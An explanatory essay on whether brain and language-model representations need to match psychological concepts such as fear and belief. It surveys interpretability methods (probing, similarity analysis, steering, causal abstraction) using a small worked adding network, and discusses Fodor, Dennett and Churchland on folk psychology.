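# Do neural representations need to match human psychological concepts? Brains, language models and the categories of psychology

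## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

A neural representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial neural network, that stands for something and that the system uses to stand for it. Human psychological concepts are the categories people apply to minds, such as belief, desire, fear, memory and attention. Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disputed whether neural representations must match these concepts. The dispute now extends to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, because researchers have begun to look inside them and give psychological names to what they find.

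Fear is a good example. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity on the stories and identified what distinguished each emotion from the others. The pattern they found for "afraid" becomes strong when, for instance, a user writes that someone is breaking into the apartment and the phone is almost dead, even though the message contains no word for fear. The words whose probability the pattern raises most include "panic" and "terror".

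### Layers, activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which are stages of calculation. Each layer combines the lists with information from earlier in the text and passes new lists to the next layer. The weights, which determine how each layer calculates, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one piece of input, so activations change with the text.

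Different layers hold different information. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more, and they varied only the dose. In the early layers, the pattern for "terrified" showed no clear difference between 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In the late layers, it was markedly stronger at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening dose.

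A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that someone proposes as a unit of what the network represents. A list of numbers marks a point in space, and the difference between two points gives a direction. In an invented example where activations have three numbers instead of thousands, they average (2, 5, 1) over the fear stories and (2, 3, 2) over the stories for all the emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 2, −1), the candidate feature for fear. To score a new text, researchers multiply its activation by the feature, number by number, and add up the results. An activation of (1, 6, 0) scores 12, and one of (1, 1, 4) scores −2. Researchers call a feature "active" when its score is high. The Anthropic team used this method and also removed the main ways that activations vary across emotionally neutral text.

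Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property off the activations, and they steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its activations and observing what changes. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what an artificial network computes by examining its activations and weights. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides the field into algorithmic work, on the procedures a network carries out, and representational work, on what its internal patterns stand for. The search for a fear pattern is representational work.

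### What the label "fear" leaves open

To label the pattern "fear" is to claim that it accompanies fear across many kinds of text and doesn't just reflect a few telltale words or an incidental feature of the stories. The Tylenol test supports that claim because the wording hardly changes between the two versions. The team also claims that such patterns influence what the model writes.

None of this means that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that they do not draw that conclusion. The label also doesn't specify whose fear the pattern represents. The pattern can respond to fear in the user's messages, the model's own replies or stories about other people. In the Tylenol case the user is cheerful, so the pattern cannot be following the user's stated mood, and the team interprets it as an assessment of the situation. They also looked for persistent activity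 representing the lasting emotional state of one character, such as the Assistant in whose voice the model answers, and found no evidence of it. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, although the model can still keep track of a character's emotions by drawing on earlier text.

The pattern may also cover only part of fear. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, describes fear as a family of states that involve attention to a threat, heightened readiness, changed choices of action, and a tendency to move on to vigilance, withdrawal or confrontation. Zare accepts that emotion patterns in language models affect behaviour, but points out that nobody has yet shown that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as an emotion does. Zare also distinguishes what a state is like for the system, its causal role, and its relations to the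 system's other states, and evidence on any one of these does not settle the others.

The researchers started with English emotion words, so their method would return one pattern per word and could not find a category that English lacks. They note that the same method would extract many other concepts, including ones like hunger and physical soreness that hardly apply to a language model. Finding a fear pattern this way therefore doesn't show whether fear is one of the main divisions the network relies on or one of countless distinctions that a researcher could recover by looking for it.

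### Everyday words and scientific constructs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, emotions and character. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, or stayed at home because she was afraid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a mainstream view among analytic philosophers treats this practice as a theory that posits hidden causes linking what people perceive to what they do. Much of law, education and clinical work also relies on folk psychology.

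Scientific psychology has its own categories, called constructs, such as working memory, the capacity to hold a few items in mind while using them. Psychologists don't observe working memory directly but infer it from how people perform on tests, so they need reasons to think that a test measures working memory and not, say, motivation or reading speed. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the term "construct validity" for this problem. An interpretability researcher who finds a pattern that might represent fear faces a version of this problem.

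Many psychological constructs began as everyday words, so it is hard to separate scientific concepts from everyday ones. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, proposes that a use of "belief" or "intention" is scientific when theory and experiment govern it, regardless of where the word came from. Physics took "time" from ordinary speech, in which two events either happen at the same moment or do not. Physicists have given up that assumption, yet nobody calls their notion of time folk physics. Hochstein's parallel in psychology is the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their beliefs and intentions, together with social norms and how much control they think they have. Most people do not work through those extra terms when reasoning about a neighbour. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* makes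 a similar observation about attention and memory, two largely everyday concepts whose content changed as psychologists studied them experimentally.

Others think these inherited terms do harm. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, complains that neuroscientists use the same terms for what they want to explain and for the explanation, as in "we remember because we have memory". He says they then look for a brain region whose boundaries match the term. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* argues that calling the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, a fear generator suggests that it produces the feeling of fear, even if scientists mean only a bodily response. Labeling a language model's activations "fear" carries the same risk.

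I find no real contradiction here.

### Propositional attitudes

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. The proposition is the part after "that", which can be true or false, and the attitude is the person's relation to it. One person may believe that it will rain, another may hope that it will, and a third may fear that it will. Fear of spiders lacks this form because its object is spiders, not a proposition. Some attitudes can also be given numbers. Someone who puts the chance of rain at one in four has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.25.

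Chalmers argues that finding concepts inside an AI system is not enough to identify its attitudes. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing either an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. Even knowing the whole proposition would not reveal the attitude, and a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. The fear pattern is a concept in this sense, because it indicates that fear is relevant but not who fears what.

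Attitudes can also be stored or active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, even while not thinking about Paris. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional. When the person reads a medal table and judges that France has beaten Australia, the judgement is occurrent, meaning that it is happening at that moment. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the stored beliefs and the activations would encode the current judgements. A researcher who records activations while a model reads a cake recipe should therefore not expect to find what the model has stored about Paris.

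### Marr's three levels

Two people can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it "has" fear or memory, because they are describing it at different levels. The usual scheme for separating these levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguishes three in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level, which Marr calls computational, covers what the register computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Addition is the operation that meets all these expectations. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the register uses to add. It might represent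 prices in decimal digits, start from the right and carry whenever a column exceeds nine. With Roman numerals it would need a different and clumsier procedure. The implementation level covers the hardware, which may be wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure as the register using quite different hardware.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that these are levels of analysis, not levels of wholes and parts. All three describe the same cash register. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so an explanation has to be given at the right one. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanisms. But an explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, would satisfy few people if it described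 only the neurons and never mentioned the two possible cubes.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. At the computational level, a language model's training task is to predict the next token. Knowing this is enough to explain some odd behaviour, and to predict effects of this kind without looking inside the model. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text.

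Confusing levels has already caused problems in interpretability. Researchers who analyzed small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) reached different conclusions about how the networks do it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels, and finds one common solution behind circuits that look different.

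"Fear" could describe part of the task, since anyone predicting what a frightened character will write next has to take the fright into account. It could also describe a quantity that the model's procedure tracks and uses, or name one particular direction in one particular layer. Success at the task does not show which procedure the model follows, and a direction in a layer may correlate with fear even if the procedure does not use it.

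### Three questions in one

To ask whether representations "need" to match psychological concepts is to ask at least three things.

One question is whether psychological categories describe behaviour well, that is, whether attributing beliefs or fear to a person, an animal or a language model helps us predict what they will do. Observation and behavioural experiments can answer this without examining the system's internals.

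Another question is whether the categories name internal parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "heavy-duty" from "light-duty" readings of folk psychology. On a heavy-duty reading, someone who attributes a belief is committed to an inner state that has that content and causes the behaviour. On a light-duty reading, the attribution may be only a convenient way to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who favours a light-duty view, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to work out whether it will tip over, although it isn't one of the lorry's parts. Whether or not the comparison is right about beliefs, it shows that a category can support good predictions without naming a component.

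The remaining question is whether researchers should use these categories, which depends partly on their purpose. Chalmers wants to use something like belief and desire in AI safety because people need to know what a system is aiming at, though he allows that the everyday versions may need refining. Hochstein defends psychologists' use of "belief" whether or not neuroscience ever finds a place for it. Someone could also accept that a fear pattern exists and has causal effects, but prefer a drier name for it because most readers will take "fear" to mean a feeling. The answer may also differ between terms, such as "memory" and "fear".

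## What would count as a match between an internal pattern and a psychological concept?

A pattern that becomes active whenever a text involves fear represents fear only if the network also uses the pattern. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, states that part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. Researchers test for a match in four main ways. They decode the concept from the activations, check whether the network and humans treat the same things as similar, steer the network by changing its activations, or swap internal states between inputs to see whether the whole network follows a high-level description. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a network can pass a stronger test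 and fail a weaker one.

For example, a small network might receive two numbers, a and b, store u = a + b and v = a − b, and output u. For (1, 3) it stores (4, −2), and for (3, 1) it stores (4, 2). Neither stored number represents a by itself, because u is 4 for both inputs although a differs, and v is −2 for (5, 7) as well as for (1, 3).

### Decoding the concept

A linear probe scores an activation h much as a feature does, with a weight for each number, and adds a constant c:

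w·h + c

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant by fitting them to labelled examples. For a yes-or-no concept such as fear, a score above zero counts as a yes. In the small network h is (u, v), and weights of ½ and ½ with a constant of 0 give (u + v)/2, which always equals a, even though no single unit stands for a. The probe returns 1 for (4, −2) and 3 for (4, 2).

Replacing the state (4, −2) with (4, 2) changes the decoded value of a from 1 to 3, but the output is still 4 because the network ignores v. Information can therefore be decodable from a network without the network using it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite an example closer to psychology. A linear probe can decode moral framing from a language model's activations, yet the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

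A powerful probe can also supply the concept that it appears to find. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining someone who cannot recognise German verbs. The mind-reader could use their own knowledge of German to combine the person's responses to different letter shapes into a pattern that occurs exactly when the person sees a verb. Likewise, a probe that can square numbers could compute the exact product of a and b from the small network's state, as (u² − v²)/4, even though the network never multiplies them.

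In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can score by memorising labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations in ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorising arbitrary labels.

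Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label everywhere, even though a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so a probe can do best on the control by simply memorising each word's label. A better control tests for the particular shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will yield the right answer when researchers copy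 them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls. Probes that separate true statements from false ones need the same care, since true and false examples can differ in other ways too.

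### Comparing similarities

Decoding treats a concept in isolation, but people also judge fear to be closer to terror than to joy, and one might expect a network with the human concept to have the same ordering. Representational similarity analysis tests this. Researchers measure how similar the network's activations are for every pair of items, then correlate those similarities with similarities from human judgements or brain recordings for the same pairs. As *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains, the method is most useful for comparing different systems, such as two species' brains or a brain and an artificial network. Researchers don't have to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other.

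One measure of the similarity between two items is the dot product of their activations, hᵢ·hⱼ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write the similarities between all pairs of items as the matrix HᵀH, where each column of H is the activation for one item. In the small network, the inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) are stored as (4, −2) and (4, 2), so their similarity is 4 × 4 + (−2) × 2 = 12. The input (1, 1), stored as (2, 0), has a similarity of 8 with each of them.

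If the network stored 2(a − b) instead of a − b, the states for (1, 3) and (3, 1) would become (4, −4) and (4, 4). Their similarity would fall from 12 to 0, while the other two similarities would stay at 8. The most similar pair would become the least similar, yet the network would give the same output for every input. Conversely, if the network kept its original states but output v, every similarity would stay the same, but the network would subtract instead of adding.

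Braun and colleagues prove that networks of this type, which consist of two layers of weighted sums, can solve a task perfectly with almost any pattern of similarities. They also showed this freedom in a network with nonlinear units that recognises handwritten digits. They altered the network until its activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its classifications of the training images.

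Similarities do reflect the task under some conditions. Among the linear networks, those that best tolerate random disturbances to their weights all share one pattern of similarities, which the training data determine. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure to tolerate such disturbances may explain why separate systems often converge. Even so, agreement with human similarity judgements is evidence about how a network arranges its information. A researcher needs a further argument to conclude that the network uses the information as people do. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also shows that features accounting for most of the variation in the activations can dominate the comparison and hide what two networks have in common.

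### Steering

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene. When they steer it, a strength α sets how much of the chosen vector s they add:

h′ = h + αs

If s stands for fear, a positive α should make the model write as though there were more to be afraid of, and a negative α should do the opposite.

The small network shows why the prediction has to be precise. Adding (1, 1) to the state (4, −2) gives (5, −1). The decoded a rises from 1 to 2, b stays at 3 and the output rises to 5, as expected. Adding (0, 2) also raises a by one, but it lowers b by one, so the output stays at 4. Whether the network appears to "use a" depends on what else changes, because a affects the output only through the sum. Deciding what should stay fixed is easy with two numbers but much harder with fear, which usually comes with danger, urgency and a bad mood.

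Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested five traits in the language model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as it worked through tasks with tools such as web search. Probes predicted "tool-use eagerness" and "risk calibration" about equally well, accounting for 79.2% and 79.5% of the variation. Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use its tools more, but steering with the risk vector only suppressed what the model was already doing.

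Even the vectors that worked did not isolate the traits they were named after. Yap found that all five vectors mainly moved the model along a single line, from deferring to the user to acting alone. A researcher who tested only one trait could not have noticed this. The autonomy vector, for example, cut the model's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, which on its own looks like strong evidence for a representation of autonomy.

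Other studies confirm that successful decoding and successful steering do not always go together. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between how well steering worked and how far apart the activations for positive and negative examples were. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that steering vectors could make models perform tasks even where a standard decoder, which applies the model's own output weights to its activations, could not recover the right answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of ten such cases. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

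Steering can also create states that never occur naturally. If a and b are whole numbers, u and v are always both even or both odd. Adding (1, 0) to (4, −2) gives (5, −2), which no input could produce, so the result shows how the network handles an artificial state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention, including simple ones based on a difference of averages, push activations away from their natural distribution.

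### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction asks whether an entire high-level description holds, not just whether one pattern has an effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, runs the network on one input, and replaces part of its state with the value from another input. The output should be what the algorithm gives after the corresponding replacement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as an equation:

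τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the high-level algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function ω maps i to the matching change in the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Running the changed network and translating its states must give the same result as running the changed algorithm. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

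A researcher can test the algorithm "hold a and b separately, then add them" by running it on (1, 3) but taking a from (3, 1). Both numbers are now 3, so the answer should be 6. To make the same swap in the network, the researcher rewrites the state (u, v) in terms of a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2, changes a to 3 and converts back. The new state is (6, 0) and the output is 6. The network's output matches the algorithm's for this swap and every other.

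A simpler algorithm that computes the sum in one step, without storing *a* separately, also agrees with the network under interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that such agreement does not establish where each high-level variable is represented. Establishing that requires assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables. In the small network, *a* gets its own part only after the researcher has mixed the units.

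Such mixing is often necessary in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies the pairs as alike if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find the intermediate results in groups of units, but did find them after rotating the space of activations.

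### When any network matches any algorithm

A rotation is a mild form of mixing, but a mapping can be much more complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Every output must be reachable from every layer. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order.

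The small network shows how this can happen. One absurd way to add a and b is to multiply them, divide the product by b, then add b. This gives the right sum whenever b is not zero. If we run it on (1, 3) but swap in the product from (6, 2), which is 12, we get 12/3 + 3 = 7. In the network, a product of 12 with b equal to 3 means that a is 4, so the matching state is (7, 1) and the output is also 7. Every such swap succeeds, although the network never multiplies or divides. The mapping does those calculations instead, just as the powerful probe did the computing earlier.

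Sutter and colleagues then tested a case their theorem doesn't cover, using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a complex mapping, the untrained models agreed with the algorithm on 100% of swaps. Linear mappings came close to full agreement only in the fully trained model, and their agreement rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

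Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. Researchers want to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried, and a mapping built around known cases may not help. For example, suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the answers. If she does this by comparing pairs, she should be able to do the same with up and down arrows once she can tell them apart.

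Generalisation to new cases is a better reason to restrict mappings than simplicity alone, because testing on new cases can show that a restriction is wrong. The absurd adding algorithm fails when b is zero. It gives no answer for (5, 0), while the network outputs 5. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the complex mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training data. Linear mappings are also worth trying first because later layers take weighted sums of the activations and can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly nonlinear codes, and Sutter and colleagues recommend the linear restriction only where there is reason to think the concept is stored linearly.

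Geiger and colleagues also require that a representation can be wrong. If a network treats two different faces as matching and then answers incorrectly, we can explain the mistake by saying that it represented the faces as the same. An algorithm adjusted to reproduce every mistake would fit the network better, but none of those mistakes would then count as errors. An algorithm that fits slightly less well may therefore be the better explanation.

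### Linear mappings can mislead too

In the small network, replacing the whole state for (1, 3) with the state for (3, 1) leaves the output at 4. Replacing only a raises it to 6, and replacing only b lowers it to 2. Replacing part of the state can change the output more than replacing all of it, because the rest can have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole.

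Researchers often find the part to swap by training a method that is rewarded for changing the output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model judging a film review, one direction learned this way moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the entire state at the same place. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the method to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect therefore shows that a direction can change the output, but not necessarily that the network normally uses it that way.

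An intervention on a network can even change the output by exactly the right amount through the wrong route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. With the weights that Tanyel and Ayvaz use, the network stores an input x as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero without intervention. Suppose we run the network on 0 and swap in the state for 1, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The state becomes (½, ½, 0) and the output is 1, as it should be for an input of 1. But this output comes from the second unit, while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still at zero. Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion or a hidden ability of the network.

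No complete safeguard exists yet. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial ones: giving each high-level variable a separate part of the system, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once to expose interactions.

### Concepts that share their examples

A network can pass all four tests for a concept even when the pattern represents something else. Freiesleben gives the example of a set of images in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. A vector that separates the basketballs from everything else may represent basketballs or the colour orange, and there is no way to tell which from the images.

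The same can happen in the small network if b is 3 in every example. A probe can then compute a as u − 3 and always be correct. Copying u from one input to another also changes the output exactly as replacing a should. The confusion shows up only in an example with a different b. For (3, 1), the probe returns 1 instead of 3.

Fear and danger overlap in a similar way, since stories about frightened people are mostly about threats. The result of the Tylenol test on Claude fits "danger" at least as well as "fear". To separate the two, researchers need cases of fear without danger, such as someone terrified of a harmless spider, and cases of danger without fear, such as someone calmly walking across thin ice.

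## Do mental states have to correspond to separate parts of a mind's machinery?

Researchers who probe, steer or swap parts of a network are looking for something inside it that corresponds to a concept. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether human mental states, especially beliefs, correspond to anything similar in the brain. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs are separate structures in the brain. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought people have beliefs because their behaviour fits a certain pattern, however their brains produce it. Paul Churchland thought there may be no beliefs at all.

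### Beliefs as sentences in the brain

Fodor starts from the success of everyday psychology. If a woman believes that the shop closes at five on Sundays, and then realises that today is Sunday, she will probably conclude that it closes at five today. We can predict this from the content of her beliefs without knowing anything about her brain. Fodor argues that the prediction works because her brain contains structures with that content, rather like sentences in an inner language, and that thinking consists of operations on them. According to this theory, called the language of thought hypothesis, beliefs are physical structures in the head.

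People do not always do what their beliefs and desires would lead us to expect. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), Fodor would explain this by saying that the inner process follows the expected pattern exactly, but slips, distractions and observers' mistakes blur it.

Dennett objects that behaviour can be orderly without an inner process that has the same order. A bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics although the bird contains no representation of them. Evolution and learning could likewise have shaped brains to behave much as a reasoner with beliefs would, without storing the beliefs one by one. Dennett and Churchland also suggest that beliefs seem so definite partly because we report our states of mind in words. Words are discrete, so a report can make a complicated and graded state look like a single belief. Dennett admits that these arguments do not refute Fodor.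 They do mean that good predictions of behaviour are not enough to establish that there are sentences in the brain.

### The same state in different machinery

Fodor thought that the same mental state could take different physical forms in different people. In *Special Sciences* (1974), he argues that a science can have good laws whose categories match no category in physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, usually put as "bad money drives out good". The law concerns monetary exchanges, which can involve handing over strings of wampum (shell beads), passing dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but the events have nothing interesting in common physically, so a description in physics that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives. Fodor denies that such a list is a natural kind, meaning a category that figures in scientific laws. For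 example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. The combined statement that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat" is true, but it is not a law.

Fodor therefore separates two claims that people often confuse. Token physicalism holds that every event a science describes is a physical event. Type physicalism holds that every property in a science's laws is a physical property. Token physicalism can be true even if type physicalism is false. For example, each act of remembering a name may be a brain event, even though those events as a group match no category in neuroscience.

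Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the possibility that different physical arrangements produce the same kind of mental state. Fodor credits Hilary Putnam with stressing that if one automaton could share a person's psychology, then vast numbers could. Engineers can make equivalent automata out of practically anything, so no category of neuroscience would cover them all.

Multiple realisation also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. Suppose that mental state S₁ normally leads to S₂, and S₁ can occur as any of three physical states, P₁, P₂ or P₃. If P₁ and P₂ lead to physical forms of S₂ but P₃ does not, the psychological law fails whenever S₁ occurs as P₃, even though every physical law still holds. Psychologists could remove the exception by treating P₁, P₂ and P₃ as three mental states, but they would then lose the general law that S₁ leads to S₂.

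One kind of reductionism requires only that physics can explain each event and each law of a higher-level science. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, rejects the common view that multiple realisation refutes this kind. Fodor may hold a similar view, since he thinks the real aim of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws. Millikan raises a more awkward objection in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. If mental categories are multiply realised, Millikan argues, no single science can cover everything that falls under them, and the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots are necessarily different sciences. We could not then infer anything about a robot's memory from a discovery about human memory alone.

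Fodor's two positions are compatible. A mind may need a separate structure for each belief even if those structures differ physically from one mind to the next and their boundaries don't match any that neuroscientists draw.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett thinks even the demand for separate structures is too strong. He holds a form of interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing beliefs to it.

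*Real Patterns* illustrates this with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Dennett's program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars. It also added random noise, in a different amount for most of the pictures. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A much shorter message can convey the picture with 1% noise by describing the bars and listing the nine or so dots that break the pattern. Ten bits can specify any of the 900 positions, so the list takes about 90 bits. More noise reduces the saving. At 25%, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits on average to record the exceptions, and at 50% there is no saving.

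For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every dot, whether or not anybody has found the shorter description. The bars are real at 25% noise, although more than two hundred dots don't fit them. On his view, beliefs are real in the same way. To predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, we only need to suppose that he sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

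The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens. Yet people who watch it soon start to talk about "gliders", five-cell shapes that travel across the grid, although no cell moves. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of gliders and similar shapes. An observer who realised what it was could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, without updating trillions of cells. The prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray shapes might break the machine.

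Dennett holds that beliefs have effects, although some readers took him to deny it. He replies with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing the sign's meaning affects the size of the crowd far more than changing its colour or lettering does. The sign attracts people by giving them a belief, and we can test this causal claim by experiment like any other.

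Dennett and Davidson both accept that two schemes for interpreting a person could fit all the evidence. Davidson compares the schemes to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without casting doubt on its reality. Dennett thinks they can differ more seriously. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a successful scheme for predicting a woman called Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which scheme described Ella's real beliefs, which is an uncomfortable consequence of his theory.

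A follower of Fodor would say that Ella either had the intention or did not, and that a good enough look at her brain would settle it. Dennett grants that evidence from her last moments would favour Brown. But he thinks anyone who examined her brain in that much detail earlier would have stopped interpreting Ella and started predicting her as a physical mechanism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist this position is, and proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret it as having that pattern. Limits on the mappings in causal abstraction serve a similar purpose, because they stop the interpreter from performing the computation attributed to the system.

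### A theory that may be false

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) agrees with Fodor that folk psychology is a theory of the inner causes of behaviour, but suspects that it is a bad theory.

He points out that the laws of folk psychology have the same form as those of physics. In physics, a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, whatever the numbers are. In folk psychology, anyone who fears that p wants p to be false, and anyone who hopes that p and then discovers that p is pleased, whatever the proposition is. If folk psychology is a theory of this kind, it can turn out to be false.

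Churchland's main complaint about folk psychology is that it leaves so much unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, creativity, differences in intelligence and the ability to catch a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain, because it treats learning as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, which infants have to learn how to do in the first place. It has also made little progress. People no longer explain the wind by its anger or the moon by its jealousy, but Churchland thinks we explain human behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience have grown together into one connected account of human beings that has no place for beliefs and desires.

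He also uses the history of chemistry against Fodor and other functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles and not by what they are made of. Alchemists thought metals shine and melt because of a spirit called mercury. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined "having the spirit of mercury" as the abstract state of anything that reflects light, melts when heated and so on. Many different materials could realise that state, so no discovery about atoms would count against it. Multiple realisation can therefore protect a bad theory as easily as a good one. Functionalists need separate evidence that "belief" picks out something worth explaining, and the predictive success that Dennett emphasises is the obvious candidate.

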